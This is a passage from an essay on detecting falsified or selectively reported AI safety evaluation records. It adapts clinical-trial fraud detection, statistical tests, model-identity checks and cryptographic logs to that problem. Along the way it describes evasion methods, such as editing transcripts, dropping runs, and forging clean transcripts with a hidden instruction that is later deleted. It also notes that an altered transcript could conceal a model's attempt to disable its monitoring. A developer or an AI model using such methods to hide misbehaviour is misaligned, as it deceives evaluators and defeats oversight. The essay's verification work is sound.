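When a developer runs its own tests, it controls the first three. Comparing them is still worthwhile, because someone who edits a transcript may be unable to change the token stream, or may forget to. Poisson's office produced both versions of the operation report, and the fraud was discovered because both ended up in the same file.

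Suppose a developer reports that its model never opened the answer file in 10,000 runs of the programming test. An evaluator on the premises could ask for the full list of transcripts and, after receiving it, draw 300 at random. The evaluator would then compare each chosen transcript with its token stream and with the virtual computer's record of which files the model opened. If the developer knew the sample before handing over the list, it could leave those 300 transcripts untouched and alter others.

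That procedure can expose altered transcripts but not missing ones, because every run in the sample comes from the developer's list. To find omissions, the evaluator has to draw runs from the job records and look for each one's transcript. METR did something similar with the agents' message board in the Hugging Face investigation. Trial monitors do it when they read the hospital notes for events missing from the form.

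Outside logs are the nearest equivalent of the death register, and they are most useful if the evaluator arranges for them beforehand. Tudur Smith and colleagues had not planned to use the register, so they needed new approvals and had to go back to the hospitals for patients' names, dates of birth and health service numbers before anyone could match the records. An evaluator could avoid similar trouble by having the harness attach a unique code to every request that leaves the test environment, and by agreeing with the tool provider how long it will keep its logs. The provider's logs would still record only when a request arrived and from which account, not which checkpoint sent it.

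Many safety tests will have no outside logs because the developer has cut the test environment off from the internet. The attack on Hugging Face showed that there is good reason to do this. The evaluator could still keep an outside log by running a single service that the environment is allowed to reach, such as a server that issues each task and accepts the answer. If every run needs a fresh task from that server, the evaluator has an independent count of the runs. A developer could get round this by copying a task and practising on it elsewhere, so the tasks would have to differ enough that practising on one helps little with the next.

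### How many transcripts to check

The formula that explains NSABP's failure also applies to transcripts. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one altered transcript, assuming the pool is much larger than the sample.

| Share of transcripts altered | 300 checked | 3,000 checked | 30,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
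| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a developer has altered a fraction *f* of the transcripts, an evaluator needs to check about 3/*f* transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching an alteration. The calculation is different for a small pool, but the evaluator may still have to check most of it. If one transcript out of 10,000 has been altered, the chance of finding it equals the share checked, so the evaluator would have to examine 9,500 transcripts to have the same 95% chance.

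Whether a sample of 300 transcripts is enough depends on the claim. Suppose the developer reports that its model passed 60% of the tasks. If it altered fewer than 1% of the transcripts, it cannot have moved that figure by more than one percentage point, so an evaluator who finds 300 transcripts in order can accept the score as roughly right. But if the developer claims that the model never tried to disable its monitoring, a single altered transcript out of 10,000 could hide an attempt, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it. The reassuring results from medicine mostly concern averages, and a few wrong dates of death make no difference to a comparison of two large groups. Some scores, such as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, are almost as sensitive to a few altered transcripts as a claim that something never happened.

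The formula also assumes that a checker recognises every alteration. If the checker recognises only a share *s* of them, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − *f* × *s*)^*n*

ADAMON gives a rough estimate of *s* for a simple document. Among patients whose consent records both monitors and auditors examined, monitors reported problems for 432 and auditors found problems for another 76, so monitors caught about 85% of the known cases. If *s* is 85%, 300 checks have a 92% chance, instead of 95%, of finding at least one altered record when 1% of records are altered. When a forger has changed the source to match the copy, *s* is zero and no sample is large enough to detect the change. The same is true of the false tool results in OpenAI's transcripts, if every other available record repeats them.

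The labour of checking records is less of an obstacle in AI evaluation than in medicine. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013), checking trial data against hospital notes took an average of 51 minutes per patient. Software can compare every transcript with its token stream, if the developer has kept both and gives access to them. Evaluators still need to use samples for checks that require human judgement or an outside company's help. Reading 300 transcripts of 10,000 words each would take one person about 200 hours. TEMPER's results are another reason for the sample to include some transcripts that no scanner has flagged.

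### Witnesses that an AI run lacks

A patient in a clinical trial exists independently of it, so some evidence would survive even if the hospital deleted the patient's file. A monitor can ask for proof of identity, a pharmacist has a record of the drugs, and a registrar will eventually record the patient's death. When an AI developer deletes a run from its own servers, the only trace outside the company may be a slightly larger bill for electricity or rented computers, which wouldn't show what the run contained.

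Drug trials also separate the sponsor, which has a stake in the result, from the hospital, which treats the patient and keeps the notes. The separation isn't perfect, since sponsors often pay hospitals for each patient they enrol, and Poisson falsified records without prompting from NSABP. But deceiving a regulator about a patient's treatment usually takes more than one organisation. A developer that tests its own model fills both roles and has the exclusive control that ICH E6 forbids. Testing through the API restores part of the separation, but the developer still controls which checkpoint the API serves.

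NSABP could also discard a dishonest hospital's data and still have a trial. The other hospitals had treated about 84% of the patients in the study of breast-conserving surgery, and none of them depended on Poisson for its records. But if an evaluator found that a developer had altered 99 of 1,504 transcripts, the other 1,405 would still come from the same company and servers.

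## Statistical signs of fabricated or selected records

One hospital in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2), which ran from 1989 to 1995, fabricated the data of 438 patients. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* that most of the 438 were real patients with vascular disease who never received the trial drugs. The hospital's blood samples were mixtures taken from a few individuals. Its blood pressure readings varied so little between patients and between visits that they stood out from those of the other 59 hospitals.

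### Why invented numbers look different

*The role of biostatistics* explains that statistical fraud detection starts from the premise that plausible data are hard to invent, especially when each record contains many related values. *Detecting fraud in clinical trials using statistical data monitoring*, published by Applied Clinical Trials, says that people who make up data avoid outliers and produce believable averages, but struggle to reproduce how much real patients differ from one another and change over time.

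The last digits of precise measurements are close to random, so each digit should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits and avoid others. If a developer supplies the lengths of 500 runs in tokens, about 50 should end in each digit, with a standard deviation of about 7. If only 25 end in zero, the count is nearly four standard deviations too low, perhaps because someone avoided round numbers. Honest records can also fail this test, since a nurse who reads a dial may round to the nearest 10, so the test works best on values that a machine recorded.

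Benford's law concerns the first digit. In many collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit *d* is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of values begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. The law holds roughly when values spread smoothly over several powers of ten and no fixed limit cuts off the range. Adult blood pressures don't meet these conditions, since nearly all systolic readings begin with 1. Pass rates don't either, because they cannot exceed 100%. Token counts that range from a few hundred to several million might meet them, but if the harness stops every run at 100,000 tokens, many honest counts will begin with 1.

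A forger may also make results too regular. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs and a developer reports ten batches of 100 independent runs. The number of passes per batch should have a standard deviation of about 5. The chance that a batch has between 59 and 61 passes is about 24%, so the chance that all ten do is roughly one in 1.6 million. This calculation fails if the runs are not independent. If every batch uses the same 100 tasks, and the model always solves the same 60 and fails the rest, every genuine batch will have exactly 60 passes. An evaluator needs the results for each task to know how much variation to expect.

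Data invented one column at a time also tends to lack the relations between columns found in real data. In real patients, weight rises with height. In real agent runs, those with more tool calls usually take longer, and the model fails hard tasks more often than easy ones. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) describes programs that look for odd correlations, digit preference, rounding, values too close to the average, and visits dated on weekends or holidays.

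### Impossible percentages

The GRIM test uses arithmetic instead of probability. It checks whether a reported mean is possible for the given sample size, as *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* explains. If each of *n* runs either passes or fails, the pass rate must equal

100 × *k* / *n*

for some whole number *k*. Suppose a developer reports a pass rate of 63.7% on 40 tasks, each run once. Twenty-five passes would give 62.5% and 26 would give 65%. No whole number lies between 25 and 26, so 63.7% is impossible.

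The figure could still have an innocent explanation. If the developer ran each task twice, 51 passes out of 80 would give 63.75%, and someone may have cut this to 63.7% instead of rounding up. The harness might also award partial credit. Leaving out some of the 40 runs would not explain the figure, because no number of runs below 91 gives 63.7% after ordinary rounding. An evaluator can usually settle the matter by asking for the number of passes and the number of runs.

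GRIM becomes less effective as the number of runs grows. There are 1,001 percentages from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, and 40 runs can produce only 41 of them, so a figure picked at random has a 96% chance of being impossible. About half of the figures are possible with 500 runs, and all of them are possible with 1,000 or more. GRIM also can't detect a fabricated result if the forger invented the number of passes and then calculated the percentage correctly.

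### Comparing one site with the rest

Many of these tests require an idea of what honest data would look like. In a trial with many hospitals, the other hospitals can provide it, which is the basis of central statistical monitoring. de Viron and colleagues applied the method to ESPS2 as follows:

1. An analyst who did not know which hospital was fraudulent, or what it had done, loaded the trial's data into the software.
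2. The software ran 838 tests on each hospital, comparing its measurements, missing values, reported events and visit dates with those of all the others.
3. The tests allowed for the ordinary differences one expects between hospitals.
4. The software combined the results into one p-value per hospital, the probability that an ordinary hospital's data would look at least this unusual.
5. It flagged every hospital with a p-value below 0.05.

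The software flagged five hospitals. The fraudulent one ranked second, with a p-value of about 0.00007. Besides the low variation, it had reported serious adverse events but no minor ones. The hospital that ranked first was honest but had older and sicker patients than the others. The other three had p-values of about 0.03. About three of 60 hospitals should fall below a threshold of 0.05 by chance.

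The team repeated the analysis on earlier portions of the data and found that the software could have flagged the fraudulent hospital in May 1991, when a quarter of the hospital's data had been collected. The trial's own staff began a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because the team used data that staff had already cleaned. Most of the researchers worked for CluePoints, which sells such software.

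Other teams have found fraud with simpler methods. van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017), in *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure*, run seven analyses that each flag about 10% of hospitals, and investigate any hospital with three or more flags. If the seven were independent, an honest hospital would have about a 2.6% chance of getting three or more. They also applied their method to ESPS2, and detected the fraudulent hospital in most repetitions as the data accumulated. *Central statistical monitoring* (2013) describes risk scores from another trial where 9 of 109 hospitals had fabricated data. A randomly chosen fraudulent hospital would outscore an honest one 90% to 95% of the time. But the team built the scores from that same trial, and the second trial they used to check the scores contained no fabrication, so they could measure only false alarms there. The evidence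 for central monitoring therefore comes from very few cases of fraud.

The method also depends on most of the data being sound, and de Viron and colleagues warn that it may miss a problem that affects more than 20% of the data. When a developer tests its own model, all the data comes from one source, as in a trial with only one hospital. If an employee altered the transcripts from one team or one week, those might stand out from the rest, but if the company altered all of them in the same way, none would. Evaluators can get data for comparison by running some of the same tasks through the API themselves.

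### Signs of missing runs

When a developer leaves out bad runs, every remaining transcript is genuine, so tests for invented numbers are of little use. The omission may still show in the numbering. Suppose that software numbers runs in sequence from 1, and the developer supplies *k* transcripts, the highest of which is number *m*. If the *k* are a random sample of all the runs, a good estimate of the total is

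*m* + *m*/*k* − 1

If a developer hands over 100 numbered transcripts and the highest number is 990, there were probably about 1,000 runs. The other 900 may have been crashes or tests of the harness, but the evaluator knows to ask about them. A developer that wants to hide the missing runs can renumber the files.

A stronger test compares how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose the developer reports no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, and the evaluator runs the same test 1,000 times through the API and sees it 20 times. If the true rate were the same in both sets, each of the 20 cases would be equally likely to fall in either, and the chance of all 20 falling in the evaluator's set would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Either the developer's set is incomplete or something differed between the tests, such as the harness, the safeguards or the checkpoint.

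### Raw data and summaries

A study of medical papers suggests that an evaluator can find much more in transcripts than in scores. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to that journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at the journal, had individual patient data for 153 of them, meaning a spreadsheet with every measurement for every patient. He found false data in 67 of these (44%), compared with 6 of the 373 trials without spreadsheets (2%).

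The two groups were not chosen at random, so the raw comparison exaggerates the effect of having the data. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets for only 16 of 314 trials, all of which had already raised suspicion. After that, the journal requested them routinely from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts.

A fairer comparison includes all the trials from before and after the policy change, with or without spreadsheets. The share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. The mix of countries can't explain the increase, because the number also rose among trials from mainland China alone, from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. Some of the increase may reflect closer scrutiny. Carlisle judged every trial himself and wondered whether his method had magnified a bias against certain countries. His definition of false data also included wrong calculations,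 so the figures do not measure fraud alone. He considered 43 of the 526 trials fatally flawed.

Carlisle also had a test for summary data. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups' averages for traits such as age and weight should differ only by chance, so groups that are too different or too similar are suspicious. The test can be powerful across many papers. After Carlisle used it in 2012 on one researcher's trials, an investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. The test is much weaker on a single trial. Of the 73 trials with false data in the later study, 61 had a p-value above 0.01, the threshold at which one leading journal starts an investigation.

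Carlisle could test about ten averages from a typical paper, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. In the spreadsheets he found repeated sequences of numbers, and blocks of copied patients that became visible only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. Three trials from the same authors shared some patients, with their ages or weights changed. Summary data occasionally revealed fabrication too. One paper reported 32 rates, all with even numerators, which has about a one in four billion chance of happening if odd and even numbers are equally likely.

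A pass rate of 65% on 40 tasks gives an evaluator almost nothing to test, but the 40 transcripts behind it contain thousands of values that a forger would have to keep consistent, including token counts, times, file names and command output. An evaluator should therefore ask for the transcripts even if the published claim is only a score, and should compare them with transcripts from the developer's earlier evaluations. Carlisle's 44% does not show how often AI developers supply false data, which nobody has measured. Finding the false data also took him a lot of work, and he missed some of it on a first reading. In one trial, he noticed the repeated sequences only at the fourth revision of the paper.

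### How many flags are false alarms

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 records are fabricated, and that a test flags 80% of fabricated records and 5% of honest ones. It flags 80 of the 100 fabricated records and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of flagged records that are fabricated is

80 / (80 + 495)

or about 14%. For comparison, *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites an estimate that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct. If 2% of records were fabricated, about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

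A second test can help. If it is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 72% of the records that fail both will be fabricated. But two tests of the same record often make the same error, because a real but unusual patient may have both odd blood pressures and odd laboratory results, as at the hospital that ranked first in ESPS2.

The total number of flags can also be informative. If all 10,000 records were honest, the test would flag about 500, with a standard deviation of 22. A total of 575 is more than three standard deviations higher, which is good evidence that something is wrong even though most individual flags are mistaken. But the evaluator would need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If it were 5.75% rather than 5%, honest records alone would produce about 575 flags.

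An anomaly also can't show why the data are odd. Carlisle mentions PREDIMED, a trial whose summary figures were so improbable (a p-value below 10^−21) that they led to an investigation and the paper's retraction. He counts it as the only one of his earlier discoveries in which the authors had not set out to deceive. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can separate honest error from fraud. An evaluator who finds an anomaly should therefore use it to choose which records to check against their source before accusing anyone.

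### Is the API serving the claimed model?

Statistical tests can also help with identity, because models differ in how they word their answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts several times to an API and to a trusted copy of the model. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. Writing *k* for that count, they calculate

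average *k* within the API's answers + average *k* within the trusted answers − 2 × average *k* between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To learn how far from zero it might be by chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, and allowed a 5% false alarm rate. Its median detection rate was 77.4% for changes such as watermarking or quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save money. It always detected a swap for a completely different model, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. The team then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11.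 The test could not show whether these services had quantized the model, set it up incorrectly or replaced it. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services were included in the audit and all passed.

A provider that wants to avoid detection can substitute another model on only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a quantized version, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest one. They also trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals by their text, but these did no better than chance. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the provider can put a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only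 those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no existing software method was reliable against a determined provider.

Newer tests detect partial substitution better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, has the auditor run the claimed model locally and measure how improbable each answer is under that model. The score for an answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

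where *s* is the surprisal of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the average surprisal at that point if the claimed model had written the text, *σ*² is its variance, and the sums run over all tokens. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together. The method therefore adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

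When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It falsely flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. In the same company's comparison, the test from Gao and colleagues, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected a 10% substitution. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one combination, where an older release of the same model supplied the substitute answers, and doubling the number of requests did not help.

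An auditor who has a reference can now detect full model substitution cheaply. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored set from the official API. At this size, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for the four models on which the team varied the number of questions, and an audit cost less than five cents. The test was also easy to set off by accident, since adding even a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the settings could make it flag an unchanged model.

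Substitution happens in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found 187 research papers that had used such services. Of 24 model services from three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, the resellers' versions sometimes scored as less harmful than the official model and sometimes as nearly twice as harmful, so a researcher could have published a safety result about the wrong model.

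All these tests need a trusted reference, which a reseller's customer can get from the official API or by downloading open weights. An evaluator of an unreleased model has none, because every copy comes from the developer. The evaluator can still check whether the model changed during the evaluation by putting the same questions to the API at the start and end, but this would not detect a wrong checkpoint that the developer served throughout. After release, the evaluator can buy access through an ordinary account that the developer won't recognise and compare the public model's answers with those saved from the evaluation. As with Llama 4 Maverick, this can expose a switch only after the release decision.

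### Forgeries made with a real model

The tests for invented numbers work because people are bad at inventing data, but language models can now invent it for them. Taloni and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 create a dataset for a fictitious comparison of two eye operations, in which one did better. Specialists who examined the dataset for *Nature* found that too many patients' ages ended in 7 or 8, and that measurements before surgery did not correlate with those after it. A current model could probably run the same checks and revise the data until it passed.

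A forger can also reuse real values. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes fake samples made by drawing each value from genuine data. The digits, averages and variances of these samples look right, and only the relations between values can reveal the forgery.

An AI developer has an easier way to produce misleading records. If it wants transcripts of a model that never opens the answer file, it can run the real model in the real harness with a hidden instruction to leave the file alone, then delete the instruction from the record. The model wrote every word and a real computer produced every tool result, so the lengths and times are related as they should be. The developer needs no skill in statistics and can produce 1,000 such transcripts by paying for 1,000 runs.

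| Test | What it can catch | Does it work against forgeries made with the real model? |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Benford's law, variance and correlations | Numbers that a person invented, or copied records | No |
| GRIM | Percentages that don't fit the number of runs | No, if the developer calculates the score from the forged runs |
| Comparison between the developer's own batches | Changes to a minority of the batches | Only if the developer leaves most batches alone |
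| Comparison of frequencies with the evaluator's own runs | Missing runs and hidden instructions | Yes, if the API serves the same checkpoint without the hidden instruction |
| Comparison of wording with the evaluator's own runs | A different model or a hidden instruction | Yes, on the same condition |
| Comparison with the public model after release | A different model during the evaluation | Yes, but only for models that the developer releases |

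The remaining tests all compare the developer's transcripts with answers that the evaluator collected. The sensitivity to system prompts that Miao and colleagues observed causes a false alarm when a reseller adds a harmless prompt, but it is useful here because the evaluator wants to detect any undisclosed instruction in the developer's test. In agent runs, the evaluator should compare the model's first response to each task, because the runs diverge after that. The evaluator also needs to match the developer's stated settings, or an innocent difference in settings will set off the same alarm.

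Frequencies are probably better evidence than wording when the claim is that a model never misbehaves, because they measure the behaviour itself. In the earlier example, the evaluator's own 1,000 runs were enough to contradict the developer's clean record. But if the model misbehaved in only one run in 1,000, the evaluator would expect a single case, which would not differ meaningfully from zero.

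A developer can defeat both comparisons by placing the same hidden instruction, or the same wrong checkpoint, behind the API. The two sets of answers will then agree, and no statistical test of them can show that both are misleading. To rule this out, the evaluator would need proof of which model and instructions the server ran.

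## Fixing records in advance: commitments and tamper-evident logs

Statistical tests look for changes and gaps in records that the developer may have held for weeks. Cryptography lets an evaluator fix a record early, so that any later change can be detected. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, a one-letter change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

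A developer can use a hash to make a commitment to a file before anyone sees it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, require a commitment to be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can later produce a different file that fits it. A bare hash is not always hiding. If it covers only the planned number of runs, anyone can hash every number up to 10,000 and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to join a long random number *ρ* to the message *m* and publish

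*c* = *H*(*ρ* ‖ *m*)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The developer later reveals *ρ* and *m*, and anyone can recalculate *c*.

### One changed word in four transcripts

Suppose a developer logs four transcripts, and a toy hash function gives them the values 17, 42, 58 and 93. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results the same way until only one value, the root, remains. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the combination of *x* and *y* be the last two digits of 3*x* + 7*y*.

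| | Transcripts 1 and 2 | Transcripts 3 and 4 | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 17 and 42 give 45 | 58 and 93 give 25 | 45 and 25 give 10 |
| One word changed in transcript 3 | 17 and 42 give 45 | 71 and 93 give 64 | 45 and 64 give 83 |

The developer gives the evaluator the root, 10, on the day of the test. A week later an employee changes "opened the answer file" to "ignored the answer file" in transcript 3, and its hash goes from 58 to 71. The evaluator recalculates the root, gets 83, and knows that somebody has altered the log. A forger could soon find another wording that still gave 10 because the values in this example have only two digits, but no computer could make enough attempts to do the same with SHA-256.

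The evaluator can also check transcript 3 without seeing the others. The developer supplies only the values 93 and 45. The evaluator hashes the transcript to get 58, combines 58 with 93 to get 25, and combines 45 with 25 to get 10. Checking one transcript in a log of 10,000 takes at most 14 supplied values. *Right to History* (2026) cites a finding that a log of 80 million events needs about 3 KB of proof.

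A hash chain is simpler. The hash of each entry *r* also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

*Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, uses a chain of this kind. Changing one entry changes every later hash, but whoever controls the whole chain can recalculate them all. A chain or a tree therefore protects the entries only once someone else holds the latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this objection to the log digests in Amazon's cloud service, which are useful only to customers who trust Amazon. Evaluators must similarly trust a developer that keeps the only log of its own safety tests.

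### Timestamps and public logs

A timestamping service can provide the outside evidence. It receives a file's hash, adds the time, signs both and returns the result, without seeing the file. The timestamp proves that the file existed by then, but not that it was the only one. A developer could timestamp ten test plans and later reveal whichever one suits its results.

A public log makes this trick visible, because anyone can count the entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. An authority that makes a mistake, or that hackers have broken into, may issue one to an impostor. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, set out how public logs expose such certificates:

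1. The authority submits each certificate to a log.
2. The log operator returns a signed promise to include it.
3. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and publishes the signed root.
4. Monitors download the new entries, look for suspicious certificates, and check that the old entries are unchanged.
5. Browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without a signed promise.

For the last check in step 4, the operator supplies a few hashes that connect the old root to the new one. If the operator adds a fifth transcript with hash 36 to the toy log, the new root is the combination of 10 and 36, which is 82. Anyone who kept the old root, 10, can confirm that the first four transcripts are still in the log.

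*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) counts six log operators and 13 organisations that run monitors. The major browsers, including Chrome and Safari, now enforce step 5, so certificate authorities have little choice but to log certificates. An AI log would need a similar rule, for example that a regulator disregards any test result whose runs are not in the log. The technical standard for such a log largely exists. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) extends the method from certificates to signed statements about software, and lets readers find every statement a company has registered about the same item.

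### Two versions of one log

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. A developer could give the evaluator the log with root 10 and a regulator the log with root 83. Each log would pass every check, and the evaluator and regulator would discover the deception only if they compared roots. According to Kong and colleagues, Certificate Transparency still has no working mechanism for this comparison. Instead, browsers typically require a certificate to appear in two logs, and the certificate authority chooses which two.

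A witness is an independent party that signs a log's root only after checking that it extends the last root the witness signed. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can establish that nobody has rewritten the log, but that ruling out two versions takes several. Suppose a reader accepts a root only with signatures from *N* of *M* witnesses. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting roots, while a dishonest one may sign both. With *f* dishonest witnesses, an operator can get both versions accepted only if

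2*N* ≤ *M* + *f*

If a log needs signatures from ten of 15 witnesses, at least five would have to be dishonest for two conflicting versions to be approved. The network that transparency.dev describes has 15 devices held by custodians around the world, but a single team is responsible for all of them. Software can also overcount independent parties. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) records a flaw in a signature-checking library that let one compromised log count as several. Version 1.2.0 of the library fixed it.

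Universities, government institutes and even rival developers could act as witnesses for AI evaluations, because they would see only hashes. For the same reason, they could not tell whether a transcript was genuine.

### What to fix before testing

| Item | What the commitment should cover | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The weights, system prompt and safeguards | Attributing the results to another version |
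| Test set | The tasks and their answers | Replacing tasks after seeing the scores |
| Harness | The code, tools, settings and token budget | Reporting only the setup that gave the preferred score |
| Number of runs | Runs per task, and when to repeat one | Stopping or restarting at a convenient moment |
| Scoring rule | How to count cheating, refusals and technical errors | Choosing between rules afterwards |

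The scoring rule can affect an evaluation's result more than anything else. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. If METR had published a commitment to its usual rule beforehand, readers could have confirmed that it settled on that rule before seeing the results.

The order of the commitments matters too. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the test data before committing to a model can prepare training data that makes the model pass. One of their models scored over 99% on the test data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The developer could still truthfully prove that it had tested and deployed the same model. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly open to this attack. The evaluator should therefore commit to a secret test set, wait for the developer to commit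 to a checkpoint, and only then send the tasks. API testing sends each task to the developer's servers, so the evaluator needs new tasks for the next checkpoint.

### Finding dropped runs

A developer that has to name its batch of runs in advance can no longer report the cleanest of ten. It could still drop individual bad runs from that batch, so the log has to record each run before anyone knows how it will end:

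1. Before each run, the harness logs a start entry with the next number in sequence.
2. When the run ends, the harness logs the transcript's hash, or the reason why there is no transcript.
3. Witnesses sign the root at short intervals throughout the test.
4. After the last run, the evaluator picks numbers at random and asks for those transcripts.
5. The evaluator hashes each transcript and compares the result with the log.

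A dropped run leaves a start entry without an end entry. The developer can't renumber the other runs, because the witnesses have already signed the earlier roots. The developer could still blame a crash, so the plan should specify how many crashes are acceptable and how they affect the score.

The developer could also log a meaningless hash for a run it wants to hide, and hope that nobody asks for the transcript. If it does this for 20 runs out of 1,000 and the evaluator requests 150 transcripts at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the 20 is about 96%. If the developer knew which 150 runs would be requested before it wrote the log, it could avoid them and the chance would be zero. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing model providers, also holds back its request until the provider has committed to a result. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and demands a proof only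 after the answer has arrived.

### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has tried something similar without cryptography. Researchers enter a trial's plan in a public registry that keeps dated versions. In 2005, an international committee of medical editors made registration before the trial a condition of publication. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that researchers had registered 92 of 559 trials only after completing them, too late to show that the plan was fixed in advance.

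Many researchers also depart from their plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles on the subject and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies differ from their registration or protocol on a primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Some of these studies may have disclosed the change. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked new trials in five leading journals and sent the editors a correction letter for each of the 58 they found misreported. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the 67 trials they checked left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 others without disclosure.

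Registration may still have reduced selective reporting. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large American heart trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, and null results were more common among the 25 published later. But other things also changed over those decades, so we can't attribute the whole change to registration.

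The detail of the plan seems to matter more than the act of registering. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook analysed 15,992 test statistics from economics trials for signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result). Registered studies showed about as much p-hacking as unregistered ones, but those with a complete registered analysis plan showed significantly less. Such detail is rare in medicine. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) judged only 12.8% of the outcomes registered in advance in a sample of trials to be completely defined. A developer could likewise commit to a plan as vague as "test for dangerous behaviour" and then report almost any result without departing from it.

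Somebody also has to compare the plan with the report. In an experiment mentioned in the 2023 review, journals sent peer reviewers the registration details, but this made no measurable difference. Automation may work better. Ying and colleagues used language models to find changed outcomes and caught about 97% of them, at $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. Software can compare hashes for even less, but a matching hash only confirms that the plan is the original. A person or a model still has to check whether the evaluator followed it.

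### A public hash for every deployed model

Developers already have tools for signing model files. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use, which protects users if the training systems are sound. Under a 2026 proposal, a developer would also publish a hash of each new version it deployed, as part of the model's name, and place an identical copy in escrow. The copy would be opened on conditions agreed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it in every tracked area of risk. Anyone could then hash the copy, compare the result with the published value and repeat the old tests.

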